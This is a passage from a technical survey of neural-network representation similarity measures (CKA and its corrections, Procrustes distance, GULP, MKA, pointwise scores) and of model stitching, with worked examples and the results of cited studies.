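
Whether this correction is an improvement depends on the question. The corrected score is more informative about what the networks have added to their inputs, but two layers that both preserve the geometry of the inputs do have similar geometry, and a linear readout can use it. The subtraction can also leave negative eigenvalues, so the result may no longer be a valid Gram matrix.

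### Rotated codes and duplicated features

Symmetry in the inputs can have the opposite effect and make equally good codes look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) illustrates this with four neurons that encode a direction on a circle and have preferred directions 90° apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. Rotating all four preferred directions together gives another code, and a linear readout can recover the stimulus exactly from either one.

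Consider stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. If the preferred directions coincide with them, each stimulus activates one neuron and the Gram matrix is the identity. If the preferred directions are rotated by 45°, each stimulus activates two neurons, and neighbouring stimuli have a similarity of 0.5. The centered matrices have the same eigenvectors. Apart from the zero that centering always produces, their eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0, so

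CKA = 2 / √(3 × 2) = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82.

The codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. Suppose the stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° have the labels +1, −1, +1 and −1. A linear readout can produce these labels from the first code but not from the rotated one, because in the rotated code the activations for 0° and 180° have the same sum as those for 90° and 270°. The score of 0.82 therefore reflects a real difference for this task. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth themselves say that sensitivity to the rotation is not always a fault.

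They also found the effect after training 1,000 small networks to reconstruct 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. Among networks with 15 active neurons, CKA fell as the difference in the rotation of their codes increased (correlation −0.91), but reconstruction error had almost no correlation with the rotation (0.03). In the circle example, the effect shrinks quickly as neurons are added. If each neuron still responds to half the circle, rotation changes the similarity between neighbouring stimuli by up to 0.5 with four neurons but only 0.004 with 40. However, noisy training sometimes made 15 neurons behave like four. Subtracting the input similarities does not generally help, because they are the same for both codes.

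*Contravariance Theory* proves that duplicating or rescaling neurons can also lower CKA between equivalent layers. In the earlier example with two neurons, adding nine copies of one lowered the score to 0.77, and with more copies it approaches 1/√2, or 0.71. If the layer starts with 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, the limit is 1/√100 = 0.1, the same as for the distant outlier. In both cases, variance that was spread equally over 100 directions becomes concentrated in one.

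*Contravariance Theory* proposes one remedy, which merges duplicate features, scales the remaining ones to the same length and weights them equally in the Gram matrix. The paper proves that layers then match perfectly if they are related by linear maps both before and after a nonlinearity, provided the networks have no redundant units and meet further conditions. But equal weighting makes a faint, noisy neuron count as much as a strong one. The corrected score also depends on which neurons carry the features, so it is no longer invariant to rotation. A second version keeps some information about importance by weighting each feature according to how strongly the next layer uses it and the size of the activations or weights that produce it.

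### How far the criticisms go

Kornblith and colleagues' argument from gradient descent implies that CKA should change a lot after a distant shift. In the example with 101 points, moving one point by ten times its length raises the largest squared singular value from 1 to 100. Gradient descent on a linear readout then needs a learning rate about 100 times smaller to stay stable, so it learns the other directions about 100 times more slowly. A trained readout works equally well on both versions, but a new one would be much harder to train on the shifted version.

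Davari and colleagues also criticized CKA because multiplying activations by a random invertible matrix could lower the score to 0. Kornblith and colleagues had deliberately rejected invariance to such maps. Davari's group replied that Kornblith's objection to this invariance concerns wide layers and does not apply to narrow ones, where the invariance may be desirable.

The artificial shifts and the specially trained networks may also be rare in practice. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications would not encounter some of them, and say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA or on earlier work that used it. They are most concerned about models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as those downloaded from public collections. Rarity is a weaker defence for outliers, since ordinary training produced the dominant images. Recomputing CKA without the most strongly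 represented inputs is a quick way to check for outliers.

### Scoring each input separately

Another check is to give every input its own score. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, proposed taking the cosine between matching rows of the two Gram matrices, computed from centered activations:

s_i = (K_i · L_i) / (‖K_i‖ ‖L_i‖).

Row K_i contains the first layer's similarities between input i and all the inputs, and row L_i contains the second layer's. In the cat, dog and truck example, the scores are 0.98, 1.00 and 0.98.

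CKA is a weighted sum of these scores. Input i has the weight ‖K_i‖‖L_i‖/(‖K‖‖L‖), so inputs with large activations count most. A plain average gives every input the same weight, which largely removes the effect of a single outlier. The average is about 0.03 for the unrelated layers with a shared outlier, where CKA was 0.97, and about 0.97 for the layers that agreed on everything except their outliers, where CKA was 0.03.

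Kolling and colleagues applied the measure to pairs of residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. At the layer before the output, such pairs typically have a CKA above 0.9, but on average about 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85. The two networks disagreed most about how to classify these images. A high overall score can therefore hide differences on the inputs that the networks classify differently. The low scores in these trained networks reflected real disagreements, but an artificial shift that the next layer ignores could also lower the scores.

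### Comparing only near neighbours

Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, replaced the kernel itself. Their measure, MKA, gives each input a positive similarity only to its k nearest neighbours:

K_ij = exp(−(d_ij − d_i)/σ_i),

where d_ij is the distance between inputs i and j, and d_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The width σ_i is chosen separately for each input so that every row of K has the same sum, r. This stops an isolated input from dominating. Subtracting the row averages then gives

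MKA = (⟨K, L⟩ − r²) / √((⟨K, K⟩ − r²)(⟨L, L⟩ − r²)).

The matrix K is not symmetric, because i can be among j's nearest neighbours without j being among i's. K is therefore not a valid Gram matrix, which makes the score harder to interpret, as with matched positions in convolutional layers.

Islam and colleagues repeated the test in which two groups of points move apart. As the distance grew, MKA settled at a high value while Gaussian CKA fell. With MKA, the block structure also disappeared from the similarity table of a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. On Klabunde and colleagues' ReSi benchmark, MKA had the best average rank for image models, but CKA was clearly better for language models. A simpler version of CKA that also used only near neighbours did as well as MKA in many of the tests, so most of the benefit may come from that restriction.

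This robustness also makes MKA insensitive to some differences between networks. If every input's k nearest neighbours belong to its own class, moving whole classes around does not change MKA as long as they stay well apart. A network that places cats near dogs can therefore get a perfect similarity score when compared with one that places cats near trucks. Removing the block structure may also hide useful information, because some layers inside the blocks contributed little to accuracy.

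## Procrustes distance and agreement between linear readouts

Like linear CKA, Procrustes distance is invariant to rotations, but it gives more weight to low-variance directions. Other measures compare the predictions of linear readouts fitted to each layer. The two approaches are mathematically related, and linear CKA is an average agreement between readouts.

### The distance left after the best rotation

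Suppose the centered matrices X and Y have the same number of columns. Procrustes distance is the smallest difference between them after any rotation or reflection of Y:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all Q with QᵀQ = I.

Williams and colleagues made Procrustes distance the basis of a family of "generalized shape metrics". The idea comes from shape analysis, which biologists use to compare anatomy across species using corresponding landmarks. For neural networks, the landmarks are the n inputs.

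Expanding the square gives

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ).

Rotation doesn't affect the first two terms, so the best Q is the one that makes the trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as USVᵀ, with singular values σ_i on the diagonal of S. The trace then equals Σ σ_i z_ii, where Z = VᵀQU is also a rotation or reflection. No entry of such a matrix exceeds 1, so the largest possible trace is Σ σ_i, and

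d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 Σ σ_i.

Procrustes distance depends on the sum of the singular values of YᵀX, while the numerator of linear CKA, ‖YᵀX‖², is the sum of their squares.

As *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out, this distance depends on the overall scale of the activations. An angular version does not. It is the arccosine of

Σ σ_i / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖),

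a ratio between 0 and 1 that can be called the Procrustes cosine. In the cat, dog and truck example, the singular values are 11.05 and 1.41. The distance is 1.04 and the cosine is 0.98.

The formulas also work for layers of different widths, where they give the same result as adding columns of zeros to the narrower layer. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, proved that the Gram matrices alone determine the distance, because

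Σ σ_i = tr[(K^(1/2) L K^(1/2))^(1/2)].

Physicists use this quantity, the fidelity, to measure how hard it is to tell two quantum states apart. Procrustes distance and CKA therefore compare the same two tables, although Procrustes distance starts by aligning neurons and CKA starts by comparing pairs of inputs.

### Why smaller directions count for more

If two layers share a direction whose squared singular value is λ in one layer and μ in the other, that direction adds √(λμ) to the Procrustes sum and λμ to the numerator of CKA. A direction with a hundredth of another's variance in both layers therefore counts a hundredth as much in Procrustes distance and a ten-thousandth as much in CKA.

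In the earlier two-direction example, CKA is 0.9999 and the Procrustes cosine is 0.99. The two measures differ much more when the unshared variance is spread over many directions. In the earlier example where the layers share one direction with a variance of 20 and each has 50 unrelated directions with a variance of 1, CKA is 0.89. The Procrustes cosine is 20/70 = 0.29, the share of the variance the layers have in common.

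CKA and the Procrustes cosine constrain each other only loosely. Harvey, Larsen and Williams proved that, for Gram matrices of ranks r₁ and r₂, the squared Procrustes cosine lies between CKA/√(r₁r₂) and min(r₁, r₂) · CKA. If both ranks are 50 and CKA is 0.5, these bounds allow any cosine from 0.1 to 1.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, showed how this difference affects intermediate scores by gradually adjusting random noise to make it more similar to a reference dataset. When the dataset had two main directions, the noise reproduced the larger one first under every measure. It then began to reproduce the second direction early under angular Procrustes, but only at very high scores under CKA.

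For example, suppose the reference has squared singular values of 100 and 25, and the copy reproduces only the first direction, so it lacks a fifth of the variance. CKA is still 100/√(100² + 25²) = 0.97, close to its maximum of 1. The Procrustes cosine is lower, at √(100/125) = 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of 27°. Cloos and colleagues rescaled angles so that 0° scores 1 and 90° scores 0, which turns 27° into 0.70.

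The missing directions can matter for a task. One of Cloos and colleagues' reference datasets came from monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of a stimulus. A classifier was less accurate at identifying which of the two the monkey was attending to when it used data optimised to a CKA near 1 than when it used the real recordings. When Cloos and colleagues optimised CKA and Procrustes together on one dataset, a high Procrustes score required a high CKA, but the Procrustes score could still vary when CKA was high.

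They also found no general threshold for a good score. An angular Procrustes score of about 0.5 was enough to recover most of the task information in one set of recordings, but a second set required a score above 0.8.

Procrustes distance only partly fixes CKA's insensitivity to faint signals. In the two-direction example, a cosine of 0.99 would still not reveal that an unshared direction carries a label. Small samples also inflate the Procrustes cosine, which is about a quarter for two unrelated layers of 100 independent Gaussian neurons on 1,000 inputs. Xiong and colleagues proved that squared Procrustes distance, like CKA, has no unbiased estimator when neurons are sampled.

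### The triangle inequality

Anyone comparing many networks at once will probably want to group them or place them on a map. Most methods for this assume the triangle inequality, which states that no detour is shorter than the direct route:

d(X, Z) ≤ d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z).

Without the triangle inequality, a clustering algorithm can put two networks in the same group because each is close to a third, even though they are far from each other.

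Researchers often turn a similarity score into a distance by subtracting it from 1, but the result can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose layer A varies along one direction, layer C along another that is uncorrelated with the first, and layer B along both equally. CKA is 0.71 between A and B and between B and C, and 0 between A and C. The corresponding distances are 0.29, 0.29 and 1, so the first two add up to less than the third. The Procrustes cosine gives the same values in this example.

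Taking the arccosine turns the scores into angles of 45°, 45° and 90°, and the detour now equals the direct route. Angles always obey the inequality. Let x, y and z be vectors of length 1, with an angle α between x and y and an angle β between y and z. Splitting x and z into a part along y and a part at right angles to it gives

x·z = cos α cos β + (u·v) sin α sin β,

where u and v are the directions of the perpendicular parts. Since u·v is at least −1, x·z is at least cos(α + β), so the angle between x and z is at most α + β.

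CKA is the cosine between two Gram matrices written as long vectors, so this proof covers arccos(CKA) directly. Procrustes distance needs one more step. Rotating Z to match Y, and then applying the rotation that matches Y to X, gives one alignment of Z with X, and the best alignment is at least as close. This works because rotations preserve distances and two rotations in a row make another rotation. General linear maps can stretch distances, so the argument does not apply to linear regression, which also gives different scores for predicting X from Y and Y from X.

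A square root works as well: √(2 − 2·CKA), the distance between the scaled Gram matrices described earlier, obeys the inequality too.

Williams and colleagues checked how often 1 minus the Procrustes cosine violates the triangle inequality in practice. They first compared the responses of 48 mouse brain regions to 1,600 frames of a film. For 17 of the 1,128 pairs of regions, the distance between the two regions was greater than the sum of their distances to some third region. They then compared the first layers of networks from NAS-Bench-101, a public database of 423,624 designs for image classifiers. Of 100,000 randomly chosen pairs of networks, 10,128 had a violation. They reported no count for CKA. A standard version of RSA, which compares ranks, had violations for 14 pairs of brain regions.

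Violations are most likely among networks that are already similar, because 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2 for a small angle θ, so doubling the angle roughly quadruples the distance. This fits the higher rate of violations among the first layers, which all have the same design. Using the arccosine also changed how the brain regions clustered, and the trees produced with and without it were only 85.1% similar. But the arccosine never changes which of two pairs is more similar, so it has no effect on tests that only use the closest matching layer.

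### Predicting accuracy from the first layer

With a proper distance, each network can be represented as a point in Euclidean space, and its coordinates can serve as inputs to other statistical methods. Williams and colleagues did this for 2,000 networks from NAS-Bench-101 at five depths, allowing only rotations of the channels in convolutional layers. About 20 coordinates per network reproduced 95% of the distances to within about 10%. Two coordinates, the usual number for a plot, distorted the distances badly.

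They then predicted each network's test accuracy from its coordinates. Predictions were moderately good even from the first layer. Since this layer has the same design in every network, they attributed its differences between networks to training signals from the layers above. The result shows that a network's early geometry reflects the rest of its design, but not that this geometry makes the network accurate. Williams and colleagues also warned that geometry may be only loosely related to the algorithm a network uses.

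These maps are approximate because neither angular Procrustes distance nor arccos(CKA) can generally be reproduced exactly in a Euclidean space. Xiong and colleagues showed that their centered kernel distance can, because it is a Euclidean distance between Gram matrices. Sampling error can make the estimated distances non-Euclidean, but setting the negative eigenvalues of the estimated matrix of inner products to zero corrects this.

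### GULP and its penalty

Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, defined similarity through prediction instead of shape. They first centered each layer and scaled it so that the average squared length of its activations was 1. For any target z, such as a label for each image, ridge regression finds the readout weights w that minimise

(1/n)‖z − Xw‖² + κ‖w‖².

The second term penalises large weights, and κ sets its strength. Fitting the same target on Y gives a second set of predictions. The GULP distance is the largest root-mean-square difference between the two sets of predictions, over all targets whose mean square is at most 1.

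The predictions from X are P_X z, where

P_X = X(XᵀX + nκI)⁻¹Xᵀ,

and those from Y are P_Y z. The formula that Boix-Adserà and colleagues derived and used is

GULP² = ‖P_X − P_Y‖².

The formula adds up the squared differences over a complete set of uncorrelated targets, so it gives an upper limit on the worst difference rather than the exact quantity they defined. Their definition requires one target for all inputs, but their proof picks the worst target separately for each input and then averages.

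The penalty determines how much each direction counts, as in canonical ridge, the regularised version of CCA described earlier. A direction with a share v of the layer's variance gets the weight v/(v + κ). Suppose two layers share a direction with 90% of the variance, and each has an unrelated direction with the other 10%. The last column of the table gives the cosine between P_X and P_Y, which does not depend on their overall size.

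| Penalty κ | Weight of shared direction | Weight of unshared direction | GULP formula | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The true largest difference equals the weight of the unshared direction, so the formula overstates it by a factor of √2 here. As κ grows, the cosine moves from the mean squared canonical correlation, 0.50, to linear CKA, 0.99, just as canonical ridge does. The GULP distance shrinks towards zero because the predictions of heavily penalised readouts are close to zero, so distances for different penalties aren't directly comparable.

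For any positive κ, GULP is zero only if a rotation or reflection turns one layer into the other, and it obeys the triangle inequality because it is an ordinary distance between matrices. √(1 − CKA) also obeys the triangle inequality, since it is the square-root distance above divided by √2, though Boix-Adserà and colleagues mistakenly state that it does not.

### How well GULP predicts differences between readouts

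Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested GULP on 37 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They gave 5,000 images random numbers as labels, fitted a ridge readout on each network, and measured how much the predictions of each pair differed on 3,000 other images. At every penalty they tried, GULP with the same penalty ranked the pairs by this difference more accurately than CKA, CCA or PWCCA did. The formula comes close to guaranteeing this result, because it averages over targets like these random labels, but the test shows that the relation carries over to new images.

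In other experiments, on fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, GULP's groupings depended on the penalty κ. With κ = 10⁻⁶, it mostly grouped the networks by the rank of their activation matrices, as CCA would. With κ = 0.01, it grouped them by depth, as Procrustes distance did, and with κ = 1 it closely resembled CKA. As 16 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations, the GULP distance between them with a large penalty fell smoothly, while the other distances changed little or briefly rose.

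A small penalty also makes the distance harder to estimate. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved a bound on the error of the squared distance that is proportional to 1/(κ³√n). If the penalty were ten times smaller, a researcher would need a million times as many inputs to keep the same guarantee, although the actual error may be far below the bound.

GULP no longer predicted differences in performance when Boix-Adserà and colleagues replaced linear regression with logistic regression, a standard classification method. *Uniform Kernel Prober* (Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur, 2025) extends GULP to kernel ridge regression, which allows nonlinear readouts. The new distance is zero only if the chosen kernel gives every pair of inputs the same score in both layers, so the choice of kernel determines which transformations the distance ignores. The extension still uses squared error, so it doesn't solve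 the problem with logistic regression, and its proof has the same gap between the worst target and the sum over targets.

### CKA as average agreement between readouts

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey and colleagues showed that CKA, CCA and GULP all compare readouts and differ only in the penalty. For a target z, their readout maximises

(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw.

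The first term rewards predictions that line up with the target, and the matrix G sets the penalty.

| What the penalty limits | Resulting measure |
|---|---|
| Size of the weights | Linear CKA |
| Size of the predictions | Mean squared CCA |
| Both | GULP |

For CKA, G can be the identity matrix. The best weights are then w = Xᵀz/n, so each neuron's weight is its covariance with the target. The predictions are Xw = Kz/n for the first layer and Lz/n for the second, so their inner product is zᵀKLz/n².

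Let the target z be random, with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. On average, z_i z_j is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so the average of zᵀKLz is tr(KL), the numerator of linear CKA. The same average for each layer with itself is tr(KK) or tr(LL), and dividing tr(KL) by √(tr(KK) tr(LL)) gives CKA. Linear CKA is therefore the average agreement between the two readouts over random targets, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

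The average can hide complete disagreement about one target. In the earlier example of two networks with a CKA of 0.9, only the first had a neuron that carried the label y. Since Ly = 0, the second network's readout for y is zero on every input, so the agreement for this target is zero. Most of the random targets in the average are also unlike real tasks, because they assign unrelated values to nearly identical images.

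Harvey and colleagues' framework allows other choices of the targets' covariance matrix, K_z. The average agreement is proportional to tr(K K_z L), so a researcher can give more weight to the tasks that matter. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of (KL + LK)/2 give the best and worst agreement for a single target of fixed length.

### What a small Procrustes distance guarantees

The same framework links readouts to Procrustes distance. Scale both layers so that tr K = tr L = 1, and choose the penalty on the weights so that the predictions are Kz and Lz. Let g² be the average squared difference between the predictions over random targets, which equals ‖K − L‖². Harvey and colleagues proved that

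d⁴/PR ≤ g² ≤ (4d² − d⁴)/PR.

PR is the participation ratio of K − L, or the effective number of directions in which the two Gram matrices differ. Here it is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values, divided by the sum of their squares. It uses absolute values because K − L has negative eigenvalues. Its minimum is 2.

A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that the readouts nearly agree. At d = 0.2 (the maximum possible distance is √2), g is at most 0.28 when PR is 2 and at most 0.04 when PR is 100. g also bounds the difference between the readouts for any single target of length 1, because multiplying a vector by a matrix scales its length by at most the matrix's Frobenius norm.

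The converse fails when the layers differ in many directions. Suppose each layer has 50 directions of equal variance, unrelated to the other layer's. The Procrustes distance is at its maximum of 1.41, but g is only 0.2. If each layer had a single direction instead, both values would be 1.41. g is low largely because a readout penalised only on its weights makes small predictions when the variance is spread over 50 directions. CKA divides by the size of the predictions and correctly gives 0 in both cases.

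Scale also weakens the guarantee. If a label lies along a low-variance direction that only one layer has, that layer's readout makes a very small prediction and the other layer's readout predicts zero. The two predictions differ only slightly, as the bound requires, even though only one layer encodes the label.

### What a readout could extract and what a network uses

These results show how CKA, Procrustes distance and GULP relate to the second meaning of functional equivalence, that linear readouts can recover the same targets from both layers. The relation is strongest when the two layers match almost perfectly, or when the measure uses the same penalty a researcher would use in a readout. Intermediate scores reflect average agreement over targets, so readouts may still disagree on a particular target.

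None of the formulas contains the weights of the network's next layer, so they can't show whether two networks give the same outputs or which of the available information either network uses. For example, a layer may encode an object's colour in a strong direction that no later layer uses. A second network without that direction would have a lower similarity score with the first, even if both networks used the same shape information to classify the object.

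Harvey and colleagues also cite evidence that a network's function does not determine its representational geometry. In one study, recurrent networks with different designs solved the same task through similar dynamics but with different geometry. In another, the order in which a network learned its tasks affected its geometry.

Taking the targets from the networks themselves would bring the comparison closer to how the networks use their representations. If the first network's next layer computes XW, each column of XW can serve as a target z for a readout on Y. Accurate predictions would show that Y contains the information the first network passes on, but the second network's later layers might still not use it.

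## Model stitching as a direct test of interchangeability

Model stitching directly tests whether one network's late layers can use the output of another network's early layers.

1. Take two trained networks, A and B, choose a layer in each, and cut both networks there.
2. Keep A's early layers and B's late layers, and freeze their weights.
3. Place a simple connector between them, which turns A's activations X into XT plus a constant. Fit only T and the constant.
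4. Measure the joined network's accuracy on new inputs and compare it with B's own.

For convolutional layers, the connector is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same T at every position. Between two layers of 64 channels, it has 64 × 64 weights and 64 biases, or 4,160 parameters. Researchers report either the drop in accuracy from B to the joined network (the stitching penalty) or the joined network's accuracy divided by B's (the relative accuracy). If B classifies 92% of images correctly and the joined network 90%, the penalty is 2 points and the relative accuracy is 97.8%.

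The connector has to be simple because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, tested for this by connecting the early layers of an untrained network to the late layers of a trained one. The stitching penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the connector could not make up for useless activations.

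### Early results

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They replaced the early layers of AlexNet, an image classifier with an error of 43% on ImageNet, with those of other networks. The error exceeded 99% without a connector. When they added a connector and cut the networks after the first convolutional layer, the error stayed at 43%. When they cut after the fifth, it rose to 50% with early layers from another ImageNet network, and to 65% with layers from a network trained to recognise places.

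Bansal and colleagues revived the method in 2021. They could join networks of the same design, trained from different random starts, at any layer with a penalty of at most about 3 points. On ImageNet, they also joined networks trained without labels to the late layers of an ordinary classifier, with a penalty of up to 5 points. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. They concluded that successful networks learn similar representations, and that more data or greater width gives better versions of those representations.

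### Least squares or training on the task

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared two ways of fitting the connector. Direct matching ignores the task and makes A's activations resemble B's as closely as possible, by minimising

‖XT − Y‖²,

where X includes a column of ones for the constant. Each position in a convolutional layer counts as a separate row. The solution is an ordinary linear regression, which needs no gradient descent.

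Task-loss matching instead adjusts the connector by gradient descent so that the joined network gives the right outputs. Csiszárik and colleagues used B's output probabilities as the target and found that the true labels gave very similar results. They started from the least-squares solution because random starts sometimes got stuck at poor solutions.

They joined corresponding layers of networks with different random initializations, using a ten-layer convolutional network and a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Training the connecting layer on the task gave almost perfect relative accuracy at most layers of the residual network, and 80% in the worst case, after its first convolution. Fitting the connecting layer by least squares worked well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others.

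A third architecture, Inception V1, classified CelebA face photographs by 40 yes-or-no attributes. The table shows the range of relative accuracies across nine layers.

| Source of the early layers | Least squares | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, different random start | 98.7–100.0% | 99.8–100.1% |
| ImageNet | 93.5–97.7% | 97.0–99.8% |

These figures look better than they are, because always giving the more common answer scores 87.6%. At the layer where least squares did worst with ImageNet features, it recovered only 47% of B's advantage over this baseline, while training on the task recovered 87%.

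One likely reason for the gap is that regression shrinks whatever it can't predict well. If the best prediction of a direction in Y correlates with it at 0.5, the prediction has only half the direction's standard deviation, so B's late layers receive a weak signal. Training on the task can amplify that signal again, although this increases the squared error.

### Good stitches with low CKA

Csiszárik and colleagues also tracked similarity indexes while they trained a connector in the ten-layer network. As the joined network improved, the CKA between the connector's output and B's normal activations fell. The share of variance explained necessarily fell too, because training started from the least-squares optimum. CCA could not detect the change because it is invariant to invertible linear maps, and SVCCA fluctuated without tracking performance.

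They then joined a residual network to itself, starting with a connector that changed nothing, and trained the connector to lower CKA while preserving the outputs. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy. For comparison, successful connectors between different residual networks had an average CKA of 0.92.

This case was constructed deliberately, but ordinary networks can also stitch well despite low CKA. Bansal and colleagues compared networks trained with and without labels on CIFAR-10. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points.

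They attribute such cases to features that the task doesn't need. Suppose a layer has 50 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and a second layer has the same neurons plus 1,000 neurons of pure noise with the same variance. Linear CKA between them is √(50/1,050) ≈ 0.22, but a connector can discard the noise.

A direction's variance is also a poor guide to whether B's later layers use it. Suppose B's layer has one direction with a variance of 100 that the later layers don't use, and another with a variance of 1 that carries the label. A has both, but the connector can transmit only one. A connector fitted by least squares keeps the high-variance direction, so its output has a CKA of almost exactly 1 with B's activations, but accuracy is no better than chance. Training the connector on the task makes it keep the label direction instead, which gives full accuracy with a CKA of 0.01. When Csiszárik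 and colleagues limited connectors to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, they found a milder version of this effect, with task training clearly outperforming least squares.

Stitching with a 1×1 convolution can also detect when the spatial positions in a layer have been shuffled, because the convolution can't move information between positions to undo the shuffle. CKA on flattened layers doesn't detect this change.

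### When similar activations guarantee a good stitch

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, proved a link in one direction. Let R be B's mean squared error on its task, and E the mean squared error of the best linear prediction of B's activations from A's. Let κ be the most by which B's late layers can stretch the distance between two activations. Then some linear connector gives the joined network an error of at most

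(√R + κ√E)².

The proof uses the regression as the connector. Its output differs from B's normal activations by a root mean square of √E, and the late layers can enlarge this difference by at most a factor of κ. With R = 0.04 and E = 0.01, the bound is 0.09 if κ is 1 but 1.44 if κ is 10, so it is of little use for networks that amplify small differences.

Insulla and colleagues present E as a form of kernel alignment, but a high CKA does not guarantee a small E. In the earlier example, CKA was 0.94 but a fifth of the variance was unshared, so E would be a fifth of the variance in B's layer. They also note that directions that B does not use can make E large without harming the stitch.

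They also show that stitching provides no information about B when only a linear output layer remains after the cut. A linear connector followed by a linear layer is a linear readout of A's activations, and training finds the best such readout as long as B's output weights don't restrict it. Success at this depth therefore shows only that A's activations predict the labels.

### Activations that B never normally receives

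Stitching first came into question when *Model Stitching* (2023), by Hernandez and colleagues, reported high accuracy even between distant layers, which supposedly have different functions. Balogh and Jelasity (2024) investigated why in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten residual networks and ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test. They also ran the test within single networks, where each layer's best match should be itself. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time for the residual networks and 8.3% for the transformers.

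| Measure | Itself, residual | Itself, transformer | Counterpart, residual | Counterpart, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, trained on the task | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Stitching, least squares | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Least-squares error alone | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
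| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

With connectors trained on the task, some other layer often scored higher than the layer itself. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that these connectors produced activations unlike any that B's late layers normally receive. To check, they trained a separate detector for each layer to tell its normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detector separated the connector's output from normal activations almost perfectly, even when the joined network was highly accurate. This sometimes happened even when they joined a layer to itself and started training from a connector that changed nothing. Least-squares connectors that gave high accuracy produced normal-looking activations.

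A linear connector can do this because late layers cluster images by class. A linear map plus a constant can send ten cluster centres to any ten points, unless the centres lie in a space of fewer than nine dimensions. Training only has to find ten points that B's late layers assign to the right classes. The joined network then classifies correctly, but its accuracy is not evidence that A and B process images in similar ways.

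### Networks that rely on different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained networks to use different information. They gave handwritten digits coloured backgrounds. Network A learned to name the colour while the digits varied at random, and network B learned to name the digit while the colours varied. They then fitted the connector on images in which each digit had its own background colour, so both networks could solve the task. At all five depths they tried, the joined network was more accurate than B alone.

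A might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain patches of colour and joined it to one trained on grey digits. The joined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every depth, compared with B's 99.0% on digits. Stitching still worked when they replaced A with random numbers clustered around ten random centres.

In another experiment, they joined a digit network to itself and trained the connector with every label shifted by one, so that a 0 counted as a 1. This also worked, especially in later layers. The connector had turned A's representation of one digit into one that B treated as a different digit.

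The next table shows their results with larger networks. The depths run from the first block of layers to the final linear classifier.

| Early layers → late layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Linear | B's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
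| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

Stylized ImageNet removes useful texture from photographs, so networks have to rely on shape. The birdsong result is weaker than it sounds, because top-1 accuracy passed the baseline only at the linear classifier, where B hardly matters. The baselines also come from different tasks, and sorting clustered noise is far easier than classifying ImageNet photographs. The colour and digit experiment is the most damaging because it stays close to the usual procedure.

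Smith and colleagues also found that joining the digit network's early layers to the colour network's later layers could improve on the colour network at some depths, just as the reverse pairing improved on the digit network. The two sets of early layers can't each be better than the other. So when a joined network outperforms the network that supplied its later layers, that doesn't prove the other network's representation is better, although Bansal and colleagues had assumed it did.

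### Direct matching and inputs that A cannot tell apart

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which fits the connector to reproduce B's normal activations. This limits the use of abnormal activations, but the connector can still match A to B when they encode different information. For example, if every 3 in the data has a blue background, least squares can map A's response to blue onto B's normal response to a 3.

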